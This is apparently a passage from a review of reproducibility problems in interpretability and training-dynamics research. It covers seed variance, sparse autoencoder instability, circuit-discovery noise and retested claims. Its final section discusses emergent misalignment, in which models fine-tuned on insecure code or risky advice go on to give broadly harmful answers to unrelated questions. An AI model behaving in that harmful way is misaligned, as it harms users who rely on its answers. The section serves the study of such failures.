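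Fixing the plan without exploratory runs risks leaving a question unanswerable. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) fixed its conditions, seeds, threshold and hypotheses before any image models were trained. It then could not answer whether attention structure predicts robustness, because attention structure hardly varied between runs of the same condition. That left almost nothing to correlate with robustness beyond the difference between three conditions. A few exploratory runs would probably have revealed the problem.

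Ha and colleagues developed their selection rule on runs they had already examined, then applied it unchanged to two runs of a larger model. A minority of heads specialised in both runs, as claimed, with 75 of 588 heads in one and 26 in the other. These counts differ about threefold, so the size of the minority is not a stable finding.

### Finding the same component in another run

A head found in one run does not automatically correspond to any particular head in a confirmatory run. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a head's number has no meaning. If head 9 of layer 1 stood out in the old run, testing head 9 of layer 1 in the new run amounts to testing an arbitrary head in that layer.

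In the two main runs of Ha and colleagues' 760-million-parameter model, the rule selected 16 heads in one run and 23 in the other. Five of these had the same position in both runs, compared with 0.8 expected by chance. All five were in the first block of layers, where both runs had many selected heads, and within that block the overlap was no greater than expected by chance. One of the five attended mainly to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in the other. The runs matched in the block and the kinds of attention pattern, but not in the roles of individual heads.

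Researchers therefore need to define a component by what it does. They can take the highest-scoring head in each run, as Trott did, or pair heads across runs that have the most similar attention patterns, as Bali and colleagues did. If neither method gives a clear match, the claim can be about a layer or about the number of heads that meet a criterion. Since matching is a search, researchers should match heads on one set of prompts, or by one measure, and test the claim on another.

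### Holm's correction with a replication rule

*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) uses most of these safeguards, with two seeds per main design. Kim trained language models in which one stack of layers stores the context and a second stack predicts the next token. Kim hypothesized that copying from earlier text depends on previous-token heads in the storage stack. In each run, Kim removed the three storage heads that attended most to the previous token and measured the loss in accuracy on tokens that the model could have copied. Because Kim chose the heads by their attention and not by their effect on accuracy, the selection did not guarantee a loss.

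For comparison, Kim removed 100 random sets of three heads and 100 sets with similar attention statistics. If k of the 100 sets in a comparison did at least as much damage as the chosen heads, the p-value is (k + 1)/101. Kim made both comparisons with and without heads from the first layer and applied Holm's correction to the resulting four tests in each run.

In one design with 12 layers in each stack, the first seed gave p-values of 0.010, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four tests pass, whereas Bonferroni would have kept only two. The second seed gave 0.010 on every test. In another design of the same size, one seed passed all four tests and the other failed both comparisons with random heads, so with only one seed, Kim could have reported either result.

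Kim counts the size of an effect as replicated if both seeds agree on its direction and the larger value is at most 1.5 times the smaller. In the design that passed every test, removing the heads raised the loss on copyable tokens by 0.150 nats with one seed and 0.124 with the other, so the size replicated. In the three other designs with separate stacks, the seeds agree on the direction, but the printed values differ by factors of 1.6 to 2.1, so the size did not replicate.

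The replication rule would be too lenient on its own, because two independent results that were pure noise around zero would meet it about one time in eight. It is more convincing alongside the corrected tests, which show that the chosen heads were unusual within each run. Kim discloses that the tests excluding the first layer were added after seeing the results, but the design that passed every test would also have passed without them. Even so, two successes in two runs support only the claim that this design succeeds at least 22% of the time.

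## How much the interpretability method adds to the variation

A circuit or a list of features is an estimate, and running the same method twice on the same model usually gives different results. Studies that compare checkpoints rerun the method on each one, so a circuit may seem to change between steps 10,000 and 20,000 when the model has hardly changed. More training runs don't solve this, because noise in the method makes the checkpoints look different in every run.

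### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's internal activity. At one layer and one token, that activity is a list of numbers, h. The encoder turns h into a much longer list z whose entries are nearly all zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The function σ sets most entries to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and the reconstruction ĥ, often with a penalty on the size of z. Each entry of z is a feature, and researchers describe it by looking at the text that activates it. A feature's direction is the vector the decoder adds to ĥ when the feature is active. The autoencoder starts from random weights, so it has its own seed in addition to the model's.

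Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the autoencoder's random seed matters. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one so that the paired vectors were as similar as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Two autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, shared 30% of them. Two with about 33,000 features, trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared 42%, even though they saw the same data in the same order.

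Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder at each of two checkpoints and finds that 58% of the later features have no counterpart in the earlier set. This result would not by itself show that the model had changed between checkpoints, because the Pythia comparison found the same percentage for a single unchanged model.

A feature can have a convincing description and still not recur in another autoencoder. One of the unshared Pythia features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting the feature's activity, yet the feature's similarity to its partner in the other autoencoder was about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement between autoencoders decreased with their size and increased with longer training.

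In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature had a similar decoder direction in about 75% of the other 95 autoencoders. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% above, because the autoencoders were smaller and the encoder weights did not have to match.

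Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used more unstable features because they are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activity space with every seed. They may be unstable because two autoencoders can describe the same two-dimensional plane with different pairs of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This shows that the mechanism can produce such instability, but not that it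 accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

The unstable share levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens of training. An older design, which penalises the size of z instead of fixing the number of active features, reduced the unstable share to 0.3%. However, with about the same number of active features, it captured 83% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 89% for the main design.

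A study across checkpoints can therefore restrict its claims to features that recur in several autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint, or compare whole regions of the activation space. Using the same seed for every autoencoder is riskier, because shared starting weights can themselves make features agree. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this happened in an earlier study of Gemma 2 models, which matched features between neighbouring layers using autoencoders that all had the same seed.

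### How circuit discovery works

Circuit discovery treats a model as a network of components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, with edges that carry the output of one component to a later one. The researcher needs pairs of prompts, one normal and one corrupted. In the John-and-Mary task, the corrupted prompt has Mary giving the drink instead of John. To test an edge, the researcher runs the normal prompt but replaces what that edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, then records how far the preference for "Mary" falls. The edge's score is the average effect over many prompts, and the circuit consists of the edges with the highest scores.

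Testing every edge separately is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in the value it carries by the slope of the output with respect to that value. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find their Pythia circuits.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that even when they measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Choosing a cut-off then amplifies the noise, because a small error can swap an edge just above the cut-off with one just below it.

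One study measured the similarity of two circuits by their overlap, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, the overlap is 72/128, or 0.56. The average overlap was also 0.56 in the study's main test, which resampled the prompts 100 times for each of three models and three tasks. New prompts from the same source gave an average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Resampled prompts should vary about as much as new sets of the same size, so the lower average for resampling may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

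Changing the settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, varying how the method combined scores and what it substituted for the removed activity. On a task about choosing a later year, two of the resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared three, an overlap of 0.086. Both differed from the full model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable on accuracy.

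Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Two circuits with 100 edges each would have to share about 89 edges to reach 0.8. The threshold is stricter for small circuits, because large ones overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 31% of a model's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.18, compared with about 0.015 for two that each contain 3%. The measure also gives every edge equal weight, so changes in minor edges can hide a stable core.

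Better scoring can remove some of this noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed the average in EAP-IG to weight each slope by how far the edge's activity moved at that point. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

The same study attributes another part of the variation to the model itself. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits for prompts in the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A researcher who changes the mix of templates between checkpoints could therefore mistake a change in the prompts for a change in the model.

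### Different circuits for one mechanism

Some disagreement between circuits would remain even with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly with the other component switched off, so more prompts can't decide between them. An intervention can show that neither circuit is complete. If a researcher forces A to 1 when X is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0.

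*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in real models. The researchers tested whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each prompt had five random words, a target, ten distracting words and the first five again, and the model had to supply the target. There was one set of words for each of four frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed the bands. The researchers extracted three circuits per set from each of five models, 75 in all, drawing new words each time. Their method, ACDC, removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold.

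| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, the overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.366, but repeating the extraction within one band gave only 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore not strong evidence for separate circuits. The differences between cross-band and within-band overlap are statistically reliable but small, about the size of the variation between repeated extractions.

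The circuits also performed similarly. A circuit from one extraction was about as accurate on the words of another extraction from the same band, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the edges that appeared in three or more of the five sets recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. They recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that most extractions select.

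The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found using common words were correct on 72% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits found using rarer words were correct on 92% of prompts with common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reports all the results, which shows what other defensible procedures would have found. Repeating one procedure can't show this. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this approach to circuits in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. The study was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documentation is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written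 something incompatible.

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main analysis. The grid combined seven discovery objectives, 22 ways of replacing a component's activity, four evaluation metrics, three rules for circuit size, two prompt wordings and five seeds, for a total of 18,480 specifications. The seed determined only which prompts the analysis used. One objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, leaving 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the size rule in 8,279 of these, so the remaining 7,561 produced a claim.

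A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement that located the behaviour in early, middle or late layers and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Two specifications gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Nine different statements occurred, so the highest possible rate of disagreement was about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41% of specifications. The second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, contradicts the first and came from 28%.

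Mahale then fixed one choice at a time and calculated how often the remaining specifications disagreed.

| What two specifications have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Seed for sampling prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Rule for circuit size | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Method of replacing activity | 70.1% |
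| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Actual circuit size | 27.5% |

The metric mattered most among the analyst's choices, and the seed hardly mattered. Resampling prompts, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, would therefore miss most of the disagreement in this grid. But the figure for the seed comes from pairs that can differ in every other choice, so it doesn't show how often two seeds would disagree with everything else held fixed. The figure is also compatible with the low overlaps under resampling, since a circuit can lose many edges and still lie mostly in the late layers.

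Circuit size had a larger effect than any single choice. Size is an outcome of the analysis, so an analyst can't simply standardise it like a metric. With size fixed, discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits contain information. In 27.1% of same-size pairs, the statement changed even when it named only the layers.

Mahale proposes a criterion for accepting such evidence. The analyst lists the defensible specifications with a citation for each option, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and calculates the share of specifications that give the most common statement. The statement is acceptable at a tolerance of α if this share is at least 1 − α. The loosest tolerance Mahale considered was 20%, which requires a share of at least 80%, and the observed share was 41%. A simpler statement with only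 two possible versions reached 73% and also failed.

The criterion is useful because a regulator doesn't have to decide which specification is correct, but the result depends on which specifications the analyst lists. Adding ten minor variants of one method gives that method ten times the weight. The 73% also depends on this grid, and two real analysts might disagree less often if most people use the same default settings. The size rule also rejected specifications very unevenly, so one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the claims. Mahale studied one model and one task, and had registered but not yet run a replication on a Pythia model.

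Makou and colleagues suggest, in defence of circuit discovery, that the specifications may find different versions of one mechanism. Mahale replies that the circuits also behaved differently. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.015. The circuits were right about equally often, but not on the same examples. Much of this is unsurprising, because a third of the circuits had only ten edges and the least accurate were right about half the time. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time.

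The same calculation weakens one piece of evidence for a single mechanism. In models with at least 160 million parameters, Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Circuits with the same average accuracy, 88% to 96%, would agree on about 79% to 92% even if they made mistakes independently. The better evidence is that when internal activity was swapped between prompts from different frequency bands, the output followed the source of the activity at least 94% of the time.

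The results disagree partly because the two studies tested different things. Makou and colleagues mainly kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale mainly changed the method. Repeated extractions with the same settings may find interchangeable circuits, even if other settings find circuits that can't be interchanged with them.

### Controls on random networks

A method can also give consistent results when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain areas that seemed to respond, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent control for neural networks: rerunning the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. As in Kim's comparison with random sets of heads, the p-value depends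 on how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper tested this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive from BERT's internal activity. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already present in its input vector and survives a pass through random layers. If the probes had been compared only with guessing, all of that information would have seemed to come from the trained layers.

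Tests on random networks can also reveal weak measures of success. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. The description scores therefore did not reliably distinguish the trained model from the random one.

A study across checkpoints often already includes a random network, the checkpoint at step zero. Comparing against it is a quick first check, but a single random network can't give a p-value below 0.5, so more random initialisations are needed. A later checkpoint can also serve as the control if the question is whether a structure has grown since then. These controls matter most early in training, because circuit discovery can return a circuit before the model can do the task. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that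 such early circuits are generally not meaningful.

### Comparing the method's spread with the change over training

The simplest control is to repeat the method on one checkpoint with new prompts or new autoencoder seeds, and compare the spread of the results with the change claimed over training. Suppose repeated analyses of one checkpoint give circuits averaging 300 edges, with a standard deviation of 40. If two checkpoints are each analyzed once, the difference in their edge counts has a standard deviation of 40 × √2, or about 57, from the method alone. An increase from 300 to 380 edges is then only 1.4 standard deviations, which is weak evidence that the circuit grew.

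The comparison of frequency bands by Makou and colleagues is a good model for measuring overlap, with checkpoints in place of bands. The researcher draws five sets of prompts for each of two checkpoints and extracts a circuit from each set. The ten circuits form 20 pairs from the same checkpoint and 25 from different checkpoints. Suppose the average overlap is 0.56 within checkpoints and 0.52 between them. If each circuit has 100 edges, two from the same checkpoint share about 72 and two from different checkpoints share about 68, so training accounts for a difference of about four edges. Without the same-checkpoint pairs, sharing only 68 edges would look like a substantial change.

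The 45 pairs come from only ten circuits, so they are not independent. The researcher should therefore test the gap between the two averages with a permutation test that shuffles whole circuits between the checkpoints. If the researcher uses the same five sets of prompts at both checkpoints, the comparison should leave out pairs of circuits from the same set, because their shared sampling errors make the checkpoints look more similar than they are.

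Repeating the method at both checkpoints is worthwhile because its noise can change during training. When a model is beginning to learn a task, edges may have weak effects, and the method's choice of edges may be largely arbitrary. Successive circuits will then become more alike as the effects strengthen, even if the same edges mattered all along. This check is especially necessary for a report that a circuit stabilises during training.

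Knowing how a method's noise behaves can make a finding more credible. Tigges and colleagues reported that larger models had more stable circuits over training. Méloux and colleagues and Makou and colleagues both found that repeated extractions from a fixed model agreed less in the larger models they tested. The studies differ in models and methods, but if the same pattern holds for the circuits Tigges and colleagues studied, noise in the method would have made the larger models' circuits look less stable, the opposite of what they reported.

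Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to compare checkpoints should train several at each checkpoint. If two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint share 42% of their features, and two trained on different checkpoints share 38%, only the difference of four percentage points is evidence of a change in the model. The architecture, amount of training and rule for matching features should stay the same throughout, since each affects the overlap.

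Repeating one specification leaves out the variation that Mahale found between specifications. A researcher can rerun the comparison of checkpoints under several defensible specifications, including different metrics and a fixed circuit size, and report how many show the claimed change. The change may vary less across specifications than the circuits do. If one specification places a behaviour in early layers and another places it in late layers, both might still show it moving to later layers between the same two checkpoints. Mahale's grid covers a single finished model, so it can't show how often specifications agree about changes between checkpoints.

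## Training-dynamics claims that were tested again

Four disputed claims show how these weaknesses have affected published results. Other researchers retested each one with a different architecture, more seeds, corrected data or a new analysis. Because these claims were chosen for being disputed, they can't be used to estimate how often claims in the field fail.

### Fitting and compression

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used it to track how much information each layer of a network held about the input and about the correct label. They reported that the layers gained information about the label during a fitting phase of a few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase.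 They attributed the compression to the randomness of SGD and believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

They trained 50 networks, far more than most studies of training do. Each had its own initial weights and training sample, and all 50 followed similar paths. But every hidden unit used the tanh activation function, which converts any number to one between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's activity fell into for each of the 4,096 possible inputs. A second task gave the same two phases. They thought the result was probably general but wanted it verified on larger problems.

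*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) reproduced both phases with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. There was a similar contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits, and also when the information was estimated in two other ways.

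Saxe and colleagues explain the difference with a single hidden unit that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w and applies tanh. By their formula, the binned activity carries about 4.9 bits of information about the input when w is 1. When w is 10, 87% of inputs land in the two outermost bins, and the information falls to about 2.0 bits. The information approaches 1 bit as w grows further, because the bins then distinguish only positive inputs from negative ones. A tanh network whose weights grow enough during training will therefore appear to compress. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its information about the input keeps rising with w.

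The bins are used only to analyze the network and play no part in its computation. Without bins or added noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and the activity of such a network is generally infinite, so every finite value depends on how the researcher chooses the bins or noise.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the two causal claims. Tanh networks compressed to a similar degree when every update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness of SGD. Some tanh networks compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks generalized well without compressing.

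According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, the original authors objected during peer review that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the information incorrectly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried other estimators and still found no compression phase.

Later work partly supports both sides. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) noticed that Saxe and colleagues had set the bins for ReLU networks by the largest activity in any layer at any epoch. Since the largest value can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, all of a layer's activity could fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues fitted the bins to each layer at each epoch and trained 50 networks per activation function. Among ReLU networks that differed only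 in their initial weights, some compressed and then fitted, some only fitted, and some did neither. The average over all 50 showed little compression or fitting because the opposite movements mostly cancelled.

They also found that penalising large weights made ReLU networks compress. Shwartz-Ziv's later thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites a similar result in which ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits compressed only with weight decay.

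Lorenzen and colleagues calculated the information exactly, rather than estimating it, by training networks whose units could take only a limited number of values. Every layer had a fitting phase, and the output layer always compressed. In the tanh networks the last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that compressed, and in the ReLU networks none did. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) also describes a ReLU network in which only the final layer compresses. That layer uses a function that, like tanh, levels off at both ends.

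The fitting phase has held up well, as has compression in output layers and in many tanh networks. But compression is not a general phase of training, and it can occur without SGD's randomness. Its link to generalization is also doubtful, since Chelombiev and colleagues found that the two were correlated only for the last layer. Running 50 seeds could not have revealed any of this, because all 50 networks used the same activation function and the same way of measuring information.

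### The algorithm for group operations

The dispute over group operations is about how to interpret a set of measurements. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the same set. Modular addition is one example. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the earlier analysis of modular addition to other groups. They concluded that small networks learn to combine two elements by using representations. A representation assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of

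ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix and the trace is at its maximum. Networks consistently used this algorithm. But a group has several representations, and which ones a network learned and in what order was arbitrary.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) described a different algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, after analysing networks trained on S5 and S6, the groups of reorderings of five and six objects. On their account, the network sorts reorderings into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks defined by a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the 120 reorderings of five objects form five blocks of 24, according to where they send the first object.

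These descriptions overlap mathematically. If a neuron's activity depends only on where a reordering sends the first object, its activity over the 120 elements must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of one 4 × 4 representation. A researcher who looks for representations in this neuron will find one, even if the network works with cosets. The reverse does not follow, because most weighted sums of those 16 entries don't depend only on where the first object goes. Finding a representation is therefore good evidence about the network's structure but weak evidence for one algorithm over the other.

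*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two accounts, found structure that both had missed, and gave a fuller description that partly unites them. To test this description, the researchers used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network with less computation than checking every input would take. For S5, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, whereas the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The other networks may work differently, or the proof may be too loose for them.

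The earlier finding that representations matter still holds, but the evidence for them was consistent with more than one algorithm. Running more seeds would not have settled the disagreement, because both accounts predict many of the same measurements. A similar problem arises with the circuits that different methods extract from one language model.

### Training on brackets before language

Some researchers train a language model on artificial sequences of matched brackets before training it on ordinary text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) reported that this let a billion-parameter Pythia model reach the same performance with 33% fewer training tokens. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) points out that this figure came from one run.

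Riazhskykh and colleagues tried the method on six European languages, with three model sizes, four artificial languages and two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). They ran each of the 144 combinations with three seeds, training for 500 steps on brackets and 10,000 on ordinary text. For each run, they calculated how many fewer tokens the model needed to match the final loss of a baseline trained without brackets. They included the bracket tokens in the total and gave a negative score to any model that never matched that loss.

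The table shows the results for the smallest models. "Mixed" includes cases where some runs showed almost no change.

| Tokenizer | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If every run were equally likely to gain or lose, the expected counts in each row would be 3 consistent gains, 18 mixed results and 3 consistent losses. The Llama results are much better than that, while the Gemma results are not far from it. The comparison is rough because the combinations are not independent.

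The most reliable combination used the Llama tokenizer and nested brackets of 128 types. It improved the smallest models in all 18 runs, three for each language. Riazhskykh and colleagues picked it out after seeing the results, but gains that consistent are unlikely to be luck. Almost all the combinations for English also helped consistently at this size, which supports the original claim that the method can help. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also supports that claim, because a larger model improved on average with all three seeds.

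The size of the gain is much less certain. For Czech, one combination with the smallest model gave gains of 1% and 19% and a loss of 11%. The mean is a gain of 3%, and the 95% t-interval runs from a loss of 34% to a gain of 40%. Depending on the run, a single result could have supported either adopting the method or abandoning it.

Part of this instability probably comes from the measure. If the baseline's loss falls steadily by 0.02 nats over the last fifth of training, a model whose loss is always 0.02 nats lower will reach the baseline's final loss 20% sooner, before counting the bracket tokens. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing the seed moved the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model by about 0.008 nats. If the two models here vary by that much, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.011 nats, or about 11 percentage points of apparent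 speedup or slowdown.

An unusual baseline can also make several results wrong together. With the largest model, the Gemma tokenizer and English text, all four artificial languages gave gains of 16% to 18% in the first run and losses of 17% to 22% in the second. If the four models in each run were compared with the same baseline, as the design suggests, one unusually good or bad baseline would explain the pattern. A researcher with only the first run might have counted the four gains as independent confirmations.

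The retest also has limits. Its models saw at most 2.6 training tokens per parameter, far fewer than production models do, although the original study's ratios were also low. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a given combination would help. A longer bracket stage seemed to work better in one follow-up experiment, so the best version of the method may be more reliable than the one used in the main experiments.

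### The transition in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first reported it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Some of these models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during training, with a matching change in the model's weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the design but gives no number of runs for it. The original model's weights stay fixed, and training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. In the simplest version, the adapter has rank 1, so it consists of two vectors. The training data are narrow sets of harmful answers,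 such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

To look for the transition, the researcher subtracts each vector from its values five steps earlier and five steps later, then computes the cosine similarity of the two differences. The similarity is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself, so a spike marks a sharp turn.

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They also tried the reverse order and a larger adapter. They tested checkpoints on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each, and had another language model score the answers.

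The misbehaviour appeared again. In the first phase, the rank-1 adapter also changed direction sharply at about step 200, but the later phases had no such isolated spike. Rao and colleagues report that the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and conclude that the internal signature is unreliable.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Only the first phase closely resembles the original experiment, and the spike did appear there. Later phases start from a model that has already been fine-tuned once or twice, so they test whether the signature extends to a new situation. The comparison of timing is also hard to interpret, because the text compares the spike in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates for the larger one. Rao and colleagues don't report the number of seeds or repeat runs. If they ran each condition only once, ordinary variation between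 runs could explain the differences they found.

Rao and colleagues' result on recovery is more convincing. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the recovered model again, so the apparent immunity depended on the dataset. In the abstract, they also report that rapid recovery itself largely disappeared, but their results section mainly supports the narrower claim that recovery was not permanent.

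A larger retest shows how much the seed can matter. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with versions fine-tuned on secure code. They rated the alignment of answers to 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. For the five models with a significant difference on at least one seed, the table shows how much lower the insecure-code versions scored than the secure-code versions.

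| Model | First seed | Second seed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

A study that used only the first seed would have found the effect in two models, and one that used only the second would have found it in five. The second seed gave the larger effect in all five cases. By chance alone, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five about 6% of the time. The seed may instead have fixed something the models shared, such as the order of the training examples.

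The onset of misalignment also varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a significant loss of alignment. In Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. On average, models that showed the effect had learned 93% of the task by this checkpoint, which is the basis for the claim that misalignment comes late and that stopping early can prevent it. But the measured onset depends on the test, and a less sensitive one would have placed it later.

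The training data mattered more than the seed. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and much earlier in training. Medical advice is closer in subject to the alignment test's questions about safety and harm, so some of this difference may reflect what the test measures. Anyone claiming that misalignment emerges late therefore needs to specify the dataset.

The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues selected their eight main questions after seeing interesting answers to them. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also warn that measured rates depend on the small question set, the judge and the thresholds. They found that models with similar overall rates can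 misbehave in very different ways.

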